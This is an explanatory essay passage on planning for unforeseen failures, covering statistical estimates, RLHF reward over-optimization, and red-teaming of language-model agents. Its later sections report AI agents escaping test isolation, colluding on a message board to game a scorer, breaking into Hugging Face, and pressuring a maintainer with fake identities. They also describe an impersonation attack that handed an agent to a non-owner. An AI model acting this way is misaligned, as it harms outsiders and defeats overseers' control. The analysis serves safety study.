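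This reply seems largely right for dangers that the designer can name. A prior of 4 percent or more is easier to explain than an infradistribution, and unlike a Knightian mixture, it can be lowered given good evidence that risky worlds are rare. The defender of infra-Bayesianism can answer that the 4 percent depends on the payoffs. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would be about 0.04 percent, and a prior that makes the agent cautious enough in one problem might make it reckless or timid in another. A Knightian mixture doesn't need this adjustment.

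The reply is weaker when the environment is too complex for the agent to model at all. A broader prior helps with the coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, but every computable prior leaves out the worlds that are harder to compute than the agent itself, including those that contain cleverer opponents. A partial hypothesis can still be true of such a world. But so far the only evidence that agents can exploit this comes from theorems about bandits and short episodes. No experiment has tested an infra-Bayesian agent in a world it could not fully describe.

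In the trap bandit, both kinds of agent had the risky world on their lists. If the designer had listed only safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent would have pulled the higher-reward arm, just as a Bayesian would. The first reward of −1,000 would have had probability zero under every hypothesis the agent held. Every scale would then be zero, and the final step of the update would divide by zero.

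## What can be done about failures that nobody has seen?

Designers cannot list events that nobody has thought of, but they can sometimes estimate how often such events will happen. The simplest estimates come from counting failures regardless of cause.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the delivery robot completes 1,000 test trips without a failure of any kind. If each trip fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. At *p* = 0.003 that is about 5 percent, so a higher failure rate would probably have shown up in the tests. In general,

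$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np},\qquad e^{-3}\approx0.05$$

so *n* clean trials rule out any failure rate above about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trips, the failure rate could still be 0.3 percent, which would mean 300 failures in a year of 100,000 trips. To show that failures happen less than once in a million trips, the company would need 3 million clean ones.

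The rule covers failures caused by glass walls or baby goats, because a failure counts whatever its cause. It only requires somebody to notice a failure when it happens.

Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good worked out a related estimate, of the chance that the next trial brings a kind of event that has not occurred before. If *N*₁ kinds of event have appeared exactly once in *n* trials, the Good-Turing estimate is

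$$\Pr(\text{new kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}$$

This works because, if we remove one trip from the log, its event is new relative to the other trips exactly when its kind appears only once in the full log. If 8 kinds of event, such as a goat or a fallen awning, appeared once each in 1,000 trips, then 8 of those trips would have brought something new compared with the rest, and about 0.8 percent of future trips will too.

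The estimate depends on how the company sorts events into kinds. A goat, a fox and a swan count as three kinds if the engineers log them separately, but as one kind that appeared three times if they log them all as animals. The estimate also does not indicate how much harm the new events will do.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

A clean record is more informative if the designer knows how close each trial came to failing. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the highest values in a sample to estimate the highest values in a much larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, which can give different answers to the same query. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test might still comply once in 10,000 tries. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability.

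Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, their method assumes that

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

This holds if the scores −log(−log *p*) have a Gumbel-type tail, one of the three shapes that extreme value theory allows. The method estimates *C* and *k* from the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability (the chance of getting a dangerous answer) of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Looking at queries ten times as rare multiplies the exponent by 2/3, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the exponent is −2.67 for one query in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. We would therefore expect one query in 100,000 to get a dangerous answer about once in 60 tries, even though nobody has tested such a query.

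Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, that figure was 86 percent. Some of the misses must have been very large, because the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

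Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful answer because that takes little computation, although a user could succeed with many different wordings of the answer. The method also needs a named behaviour to score, so it can forecast a failure that nobody has seen only if someone has already thought of it.

All three estimates assume that future trials come from the same source as past ones. Suppose the 1,000 clean trips took place in summer, and a tenth of next year's trips will be on snow. The record gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent for the failure rate on dry pavement but no limit for snow, so the overall rate could be as high as 10.3 percent. The estimates also assume that trials are independent. The company learns little more about fog from a thousand robots running the same program on one foggy morning than it would from a few.

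An adversary breaks the assumption deliberately. KataGo's games against itself contained almost no sign of the ring attack that later defeated it. Jones and colleagues studied only adversaries who do not adjust their queries to the model, and acknowledge that real ones may.

### Noticing that something is new

A robot may be able to recognise a new situation even if its designer couldn't predict it. Anomaly detection tries to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. One approach measures how far an input lies from the nearest training examples. Another gives the system a task that it is expected to fail when the input is unfamiliar. Dietterich describes an early self-driving van whose neural network predicted the steering angle and also tried to reproduce the camera image. A poor reproduction suggested that the predicted steering angle was unreliable too.

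Dietterich reported in 2024 that distance methods had worked poorly with deep neural networks. In a test with 80 known categories of photograph and 20 new ones, two such methods did no better than guessing when applied to the network's internal features. A simpler signal worked better: the network's highest raw score for any category, which tends to be low for new objects. Across several tests, an image from a new category had a lower top score than one from a known category between 73 and 91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

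If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that balances the two kinds of mistake would misclassify about 33 percent of images at the lower end of that range and 17 percent at the upper end. The stream-insect classifier had an error rate of about 20 percent on this task in 2011. At that rate, if one object in 100 is new, the robot gets about 25 false alarms for each correct one.

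Dietterich explains the results with his familiarity hypothesis. A network learns features that detect parts of the categories it knows, such as an elephant's trunk. A new object activates fewer of these features, so the network detects the absence of familiar parts, not the presence of strange ones. An elephant with wings still has every feature of an elephant, so the network does not detect the wings. But an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree may set off a false alarm. The network would miss the robot's glass wall for the same reason it misses the wings, because the pavement behind the glass looks just like open pavement.

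Dietterich argues that foundation models should do better because they have features for far more of the world. The error rates above come from smaller image classifiers, so they may overstate the problem for current systems. But better features don't help when the sensors fail to detect an object.

An alarm is useful only if the robot has something sensible to do next. Suppose a collision is as bad as two hours of delay, and the detector raises 25 false alarms for each new object it correctly flags. If the robot calls a remote operator at every alarm and each call takes five minutes, the calls add about 130 minutes of delay per new object, so calling isn't worthwhile even if every new object would otherwise cause a collision. Slowing down for five seconds at each alarm adds only about two minutes per new object, and is worthwhile if it prevents a collision in more than about 2 percent of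 encounters with new objects. A detector with many false alarms therefore needs a fallback that causes little delay and is safe where the robot happens to be.

Near misses are another source of warning. Dietterich gives the example of a car that has to stay two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, the car passes at the required distance and its software records no problem. To detect the near miss, the software would have to estimate what would have happened had the pedestrian stood still. Dietterich recommends copying organisations with unusually good safety records, which assume that their systems have faults they haven't yet observed and treat anomalies and near misses as symptoms of them. Some faults are easy to repair, for instance by collecting pictures of a new category. Others require new sensors or new variables in the model, so the people who can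 redesign the system have to stay available after its release.

### Adding a possibility to the model

Once an agent has recognised something new, it has to fit it into its beliefs. Bayes' rule doesn't say how, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities already on the list. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they call reverse Bayesianism. When the agent adds a possibility, it takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so that for any two old possibilities *A* and *B*

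$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

Suppose the robot thinks the canal gate is open with probability 0.8 and shut with probability 0.2. It then learns that the path can be flooded, which it had never considered. If it gives flooding a probability of 0.1, the other two fall to 0.72 and 0.18, and an open gate is still four times as likely as a shut one. If the robot later rules out a flood, Bayes' rule restores the original numbers.

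The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Keeping the old ratios can also be wrong, because a discovery may be evidence about the old possibilities. For example, if the robot learns about flooding by meeting a repair crew with pumps, it should also suspect that the crew has shut the gate.

A planning agent needs a value for the new situation as well as a probability. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a newly met state starts with the average value of the states the agent already knows. If those are worth 6, 8 and 10, the new one starts at 8. The first time the agent finds itself in an unknown state, it picks the action with the highest average value across known states. Afterwards it learns about the state in the usual way, with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Over *T* episodes of *H* steps, with *S* states and *A* actions, the bound on its total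 regret grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{H^3SAT}+H^4SA+H^2S\sqrt{T}$$

leaving out logarithms. Without the last term, this is the bound for the algorithm they adapted, which knows every state from the start. Regret per episode therefore still goes to zero, and Zhu and colleagues say that their bound matches the best existing ones. But it does so only when the number of actions is at least *H* × *S*. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, the last term is about 16 times as large as the first, so the bound for an agent that starts out unaware is much weaker.

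The proof also depends on what Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition, which says that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. The algorithm explores by optimism, so it needs starting values that are not too low, and under this condition the average value of the known states is high enough. The condition might hold for a spacecraft leaving a comfortable planet, which is their example, but not for a robot that starts in the worst part of its environment.

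The condition has to keep holding as the agent learns, so meeting it at the start may not be enough. Suppose the known states are worth 6, 8 and 10, and the unknown ones 7 and 2. Both unknown states are below the known average of 8. If the agent meets the state worth 2 first, the average falls to 6.5, and the remaining unknown state is now above it. The guarantee therefore depends on the order of discovery, which the agent doesn't control.

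The proof also assumes that every action in every state has some minimum chance of leading to any other state. With 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a 5 percent chance of error, that minimum is about 0.4 percent. This assumption ensures that the agent meets every state within the first 100 episodes or so. But it also means that a robot at the bottom of the canal has a chance of being back at the restaurant one step later, whatever it does. Every episode also restarts from the same known state, so a robot that wrecks itself in one episode is working again at the start of the next. The model therefore excludes irreversible harm, and its finding that an agent can learn despite surprises applies only when the agent survives all of them.

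### Does reinforcement learning have a blind spot?

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) think that such assumptions reflect a general weakness. They argue that the standard formalism of reinforcement learning leaves out Knightian uncertainty, by which they mostly mean unknown unknowns. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* earlier criticized research on game-playing programs on similar grounds.

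Lehman and colleagues argue that an MDP normally treats the training environment and the real one as identical and unchanging. Robust methods relax this assumption, but the experimenter still has to specify in advance how the world may vary. Discounting is another limit, because with γ = 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away gets only about 0.004 percent of the weight of an immediate one. Some methods maximise average reward instead, but Lehman and colleagues point out that these often assume no failure is permanent.

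Separate episodes can also hide gradual damage. A robot might finish each task slightly faster by straining its motors. The wear hardly matters within one episode but adds up over the robot's life. And training usually evaluates a single agent, while a company may deploy thousands of copies that all fail on the same day for the same reason.

Lehman and colleagues contrast this with evolution, which has no model of the future. Zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly through waters where their ancestors had never lived. Lehman and colleagues argue that evolution produces such robustness because many different ways of living keep arising and those that fail die out, with no time limit. Each species' adaptations also create new problems for others, and every part of an organism's design can change, including how it learns.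 Machine learning researchers usually anticipate problems and train one policy to solve them. Lehman and colleagues want them to make more use of diversity and selection.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025) agree in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They assign known unknowns to optimization and unknown unknowns to a search for novelty, in which a solution only has to be viable and different. But they doubt that evolution alone can explain what an agent is, since evolution can begin only once something makes varied copies of itself.

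The argument goes too far when applied to possibilities that the agent can name. Aryal and colleagues built a learner that works with a range of reward probabilities, and *Research on Optimal Control Problem Based on Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (2025) extends the theory of learned control to systems whose volatility could be anywhere within a range. But both methods need the range in advance, so neither resolves the complaint about unknown unknowns.

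Evolution doesn't solve the problem of unseen failures for any individual agent. People notice the zebra mussel because it survived and blocked water pipes, but they don't notice any species that died in the ballast tanks or soon after arrival. If 1,000 varied lineages each have an independent 1 percent chance of surviving a shock, at least one will almost certainly survive, but on average 990 will die out. Lehman and colleagues describe failed lineages as bets that nature has culled. A company can't let most of its delivery robots fail on a public street to find the few that survive. It could run the selection in a simulator, but the robots would then face only challenges that the simulator can represent. If nobody programmed glass into it, they could evolve for a million generations without encountering any.

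The success of ordinary training on new tasks also weakens the case. Lehman and colleagues concede that foundation models are useful in many open-ended situations and that the models' failures keep changing. One of their examples was ARC, a set of puzzles meant to require skills with little support in the training data. Language models had done poorly on it until shortly before the paper was written. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model did much better on the original version than earlier language models had. But developers knew the puzzles' format, so this is weaker evidence about surprises of a kind that nobody expected.

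A company can reduce the risk of losing all its robots to an unforeseen fault by running different control programs on them. Suppose each program has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that would destroy every robot running it. If the company uses one program for all its robots, it has a 1 percent chance of losing the whole fleet. If it divides the fleet among ten programs with independent faults, its average loss is the same, but the chance of losing everything is practically zero, even if nobody knows what the faults are. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because programs trained on similar data with similar sensors may all fail to detect the same obstacle.

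### Planning for many futures

People who plan reservoirs or energy systems face the same problem over decades, and often can't agree on a model, let alone on probabilities. Researchers associated with the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, developed a procedure for them called robust decision-making. It starts from a proposed plan rather than a forecast, and looks for the conditions under which the plan fails.

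Suppose the delivery company wants to buy a fleet that will last five years (all the numbers are invented). Analysts simulate the purchase in 1,000 futures with different wages, snowfall, theft and city rules, without estimating how likely each future is. The company loses money in 180 of them. A program then searches for a simple description of the losing cases, a step called scenario discovery, and finds that 150 of them involve a city ban on pavement robots. The company now knows that its plan depends most on the city allowing these robots, and it can look for a plan that depends less on this.

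One such plan is to lease the robots with a right to return them. Buying earns 10 if there is no ban and loses 20 if there is. Leasing earns 7 without a ban and loses 2 with one. If *q* is the chance of a ban, buying is better when

$$10-30q>7-9q$$

which means when *q* is below 1/7. The managers don't have to agree on a number, only on whether a ban is more or less likely than one in seven. If they can't agree even on that, they can still see what each plan puts at stake, and they may find a third plan that does better than both. The procedure is most useful when there are many options to combine and the system is too complicated to work through without a simulation.

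The simulations include only the factors that the analysts put in, so a plan can pass every test and still fail for a reason that appears in none of the 1,000 futures. But the right to return the robots applies whatever the reason, so it is worth just as much if customers lose interest or if something happens that nobody simulated. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane that carries more fuel than the trip requires. The extra weight is a small disadvantage on every normal flight, but the fuel gives the pilot time to deal with a storm, a closed airport or a problem that nobody imagined, if extra time in the air can solve it.

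## What do the failures of language-model agents show?

A language-model agent is a large language model that can act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Nobody has a formula for a good answer or a well-done task, so developers train these models on an estimate of what people want. Researchers have begun to apply worst-case methods to errors in that estimate.

### Training on an estimated reward

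In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a program fits a reward model *r̂* to their choices. A second stage of training then adjusts the language model's policy π so that its answer *y* to a prompt *x* scores well:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model before this stage, and β sets how heavily departures from it are penalized. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) explains that, because the reward model is only a proxy, training can push the policy towards answers unlike any that people compared, where scores rise without any gain in quality. This is the optimizer's curse with many more options. If 1,000 answers are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the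 top score is about 3.2 too high on average.

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores pessimistically. Suppose three of them score three answers to a medical question (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 6, 7, 6 | 6.3 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Flattering and vague | 12, 8, 2 | 7.3 | 2 | 5.6 |
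| Wrong, with made-up citations | 9, 9, 8 | 8.7 | 8 | 8.6 |

Of the first two answers, the flattering one ranks higher by average score. The correct one ranks higher by lowest score, and also by average score minus a penalty for disagreement. But the third answer ranks above both under every rule. Perhaps the people who supplied the comparisons liked citations and seldom looked them up, so all three models learned the same mistake.

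*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) states that using the lowest score protects the policy only if at least one member of the ensemble doesn't overestimate the true reward. Adding members doesn't help if they all share the same error. Suppose half the variance of each model's error is shared. Averaging any number of models still leaves a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the score of the best-looking of the 1,000 answers is still 2.3 too high. The title of an earlier study, cited in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend.

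*A Unifying Lens* proposes replacing a single reward score with a probability distribution over rewards, and uses distributionally robust optimization to derive a pessimistic reward from it. The result is Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule, with that distribution as the nominal model and θ again as the weight on departures from it. If the distribution is a bell curve, the pessimistic reward equals the average minus the variance divided by 2θ, so the penalty in the table corresponds to a θ of 5. If it gives an answer's three scores equal weight, a θ near zero gives the lowest of them. No θ accounts for the third answer's true worth, say 1, because that value isn't among its scores.

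*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model and the policy against each other. The policy learns to score highly, and the reward model learns to give that policy low scores. The aim is a reward reliable enough for a policy to maximize without the β penalty. According to the paper, however, too much pessimism undervalues good policies, and the agent then excludes them during training.

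### Which part of the preferences to guard

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. The policy itself implies a reward for each answer:

$$r_\pi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Let *m* be the implicit reward of the answer that people preferred minus that of the other one. The loss is an average over the recorded comparisons *D*:

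$$\ell(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_D\left[\log(1+e^{-m})\right]$$

It falls as the policy makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the reference. Each policy has an implicit reward, so an ensemble is possible here too. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies, puts their implicit rewards on a common baseline and uses the lowest one for each answer.

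A distributionally robust version minimizes the worst loss over a set of distributions, and the proposals differ in which changes they guard against. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against changes in the distribution of prompts, up to a set total variation distance from the recorded distribution. Its theory shows that a particular training method converges. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against changes in preferences, and its analysis applies to any method that can minimize the robust loss.

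*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also guards only against uncertainty in the preferences. It treats the prompts and answers as reliable because more data reduce the uncertainty about them, while people keep disagreeing no matter how many are asked. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer one answer. Ordinary training aims to make 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ) equal 0.8, which requires an *m* of 1.39. If the true share could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent, the robust choice is to aim for 0.7, which requires an *m* of 0.85. If 55 percent prefer the answer and the margin of error is still 10 points, the range includes an even split, so the best *m* is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that pair.

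This is sensible protection against noisy ratings, but it does nothing about the made-up citations. If 80 percent of raters like them, every share in the range still counts in their favor.

*TPO* (2026) lets the mix of groups of people, the prompts within each group, and the preferences for each prompt all vary at once, which makes it broader than the others. Its uncertainty set is rectangular within each group, so the program can first find the worst preferences for each prompt and then the worst mix of prompts. But this leaves it open to the usual complaint about rectangular sets, that several errors may never be at their worst together. And a program that works from recorded prompts can only reweight them, so it cannot account for a stranger asking an agent to delete its owner's files if no recorded prompt involves such a request.

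### Two weeks of trying to break agents

Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, doesn't require anyone to specify the set of possible cases first. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine with permanent storage, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

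Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents, often as attackers. The stated aim was to find "unknown unknowns" before large-scale deployment. The study does not estimate how often agents fail, since a single counterexample proves a vulnerability. It describes eleven cases of failure, and the researchers counted at least ten significant security breaches.

In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner told it a made-up password and asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher pressed it and twice approved a drastic solution, the agent wiped its own local mail setup and reported success. The owner had to reinstall the mail software, and the email was still on the provider's server.

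Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email. But when asked to forward the whole email, it did so without removing the number, the bank account or the medical details. In another case, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days.

In the most serious takeover, a researcher only had to change his display name to the owner's. When he did this in a channel where the agent already had a record of him, the agent noticed that his user ID had not changed and refused. In a new private channel, where it had no record of him, the agent accepted him as the owner, deleted the files holding its memory and instructions, and gave him administrative access.

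Many attacks failed. The agents did not act on instructions hidden in images or encoded text, ignored more than 14 variations of fake authority tags, and refused to forge an email's sender. One agent warned another that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests of both. But some of this resistance was fragile. When an email claimed that someone had stolen the owner's Discord account, two agents checked by asking that same account, which the thief would have controlled if the claim were true.

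Most of these failures were new instances of kinds of attack that the researchers knew by name and had set out to try, such as impersonation and exhausting a server's resources, so it is hard to call them unknown unknowns. Several people tried to pass as the owner before one succeeded, for example, which is a search within a known category. The wiped mail setup comes closer to an unknown unknown, because the researchers were testing whether the agent would keep a secret from its owner, and it failed in a way they weren't testing for.

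Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering can probably fix from those that may require a different design. Putting the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions would have stopped the name trick on Discord. Instructions planted in a document are harder to stop, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The study used an early, bug-ridden system, so its results are weak evidence of how common these failures are in finished products.

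### Five attempts at the same task

An agent can also fail without any attacker, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how predictably it does. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each agent attempted each task five times. If *p̂*ₜ is its success rate on task *t*, its consistency over *T* tasks is

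$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts at every task scores 0.36, while an agent with the same accuracy that always succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1. A designer can keep the second agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't do this for the first agent because it fails some attempts at every task.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Most agents coped well when their tools failed or a database changed its format, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. In later releases, the agents' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely. On the general tasks, though, it became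 no better at separating successes from failures, and a rule for when to call a human depends on that distinction.

The newest models broke fewer rules in customer service. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent.

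The results come from two benchmarks with one software setup each, and another language model judged the violations. The researchers chose every disturbance and excluded adversaries, so they measured how agents handle kinds of uncertainty that people had already identified. An agent that can't handle a reworded request is unlikely to do better with surprises, but one that can may still fail, because even a perfectly consistent agent could make the same unforeseen mistake every time.

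### Two incidents in July 2026

The most serious failures of the year so far happened while developers and evaluators were testing how well agents can hack. OpenAI ran such tests in an environment meant to isolate agents from each other and from the internet. According to an OpenAI technical report, agents got around the controls and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

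*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what the research organizations METR and Redwood Research found when they examined about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to cheat, but they made a model error of their own by wrongly believing that the scorer would disqualify them for it.

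OpenAI attributes the behavior partly to tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Training had also rewarded similar behavior. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program instead gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward.

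A pessimistic ensemble would have helped only if at least one of its members had assessed how the agent obtained the program, because the finished program was a perfect copy.

The second case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

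Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs, but by the rule of three their rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. The rate of 9 in 43 for Mythos 5 is not dependable either, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

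No accident of nature set off any of these failures. The table compares two cases from *Agents of Chaos* with the two incidents:

| Failure | Assumption that failed | Had anyone named the possibility? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| False owner takes control | The display name shows who is speaking | Yes, researchers set out to test it | Adversary |
| Agent wipes its mail setup | The agent's remedy will fit the request | Apparently not | Model error |
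| OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face | Separate runs stay separate and offline | Yes, staff had seen both happen in May | Model error |
| AISI's agents target real people | Agents use the internet only to fetch tools | Not in this form | Model error |

In the last three rows, the designers had a wrong model of the agent itself. In the methods described earlier, the agent chooses and the environment is uncertain. But for a company running an evaluation, the agent's behavior is part of the uncertain environment.

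Such an agent resembles an adversary in one respect, because it searches for gaps in a control instead of finding them by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent, and if they share a message board, the others can then use its method. A safety estimate that treats the runs as independent leaves out this sharing.

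Unlike a thief, who wants the goods however well the door is guarded, these agents harmed outsiders as a by-product of pursuing a high score. Designers can therefore reduce the incentive to misbehave as well as the opportunity, by removing impossible tasks and no longer rewarding solutions that go out of bounds. How much this would help is uncertain, because AISI reports that some of its tasks wrongly appeared to have no permitted solution, but that agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

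### Was it foreseeable?

The incidents surprised people who study such risks professionally. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she initially got wrong. She had expected a few separate escapes and attempts to steal answers, but found large teams of agents, some of which sacrificed their own tasks for the group. AISI staff write that the behavior reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The agents at OpenAI also exploited previously unknown software flaws, which no list of threats could have contained. On this reading, the incidents show the limits of listing dangers in advance.

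Events in the preceding weeks support a less forgiving reading. According to OpenAI's own chronology, agents were leaving notes for one another by mid-May and had reached the internet by May 26, when an internal team noticed. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to the same kind of evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over an internal service, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, but it calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events.

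AISI also knew of the general danger. According to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, the institute had recently reported that every frontier model it tested for cheating had cheated. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

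The second reading fits most of the evidence. Nobody needed to predict a message board with 1,200 users to shut down a service that agents had already misused. The first reading is right about the route and the scale, which matter for estimating the damage in advance. It is still unclear why the agents behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address its causes. Greenblatt notes that the outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or remedies. The investigation therefore did not verify OpenAI's claim that its production setup can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests.

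Some of the remedies don't depend on a list of attacks. AISI now wants evaluations to assume that a capable model may go beyond its assigned task, and to limit in advance how far it can get. A rule against all outgoing connections blocks even routes that nobody has thought of. But agents need software, and a realistic test of hacking may need the internet. OpenAI's environment already had restrictions of this kind, with an exception for the internal service that supplied software packages. The agents got out through that service, which OpenAI has since removed from the environment.
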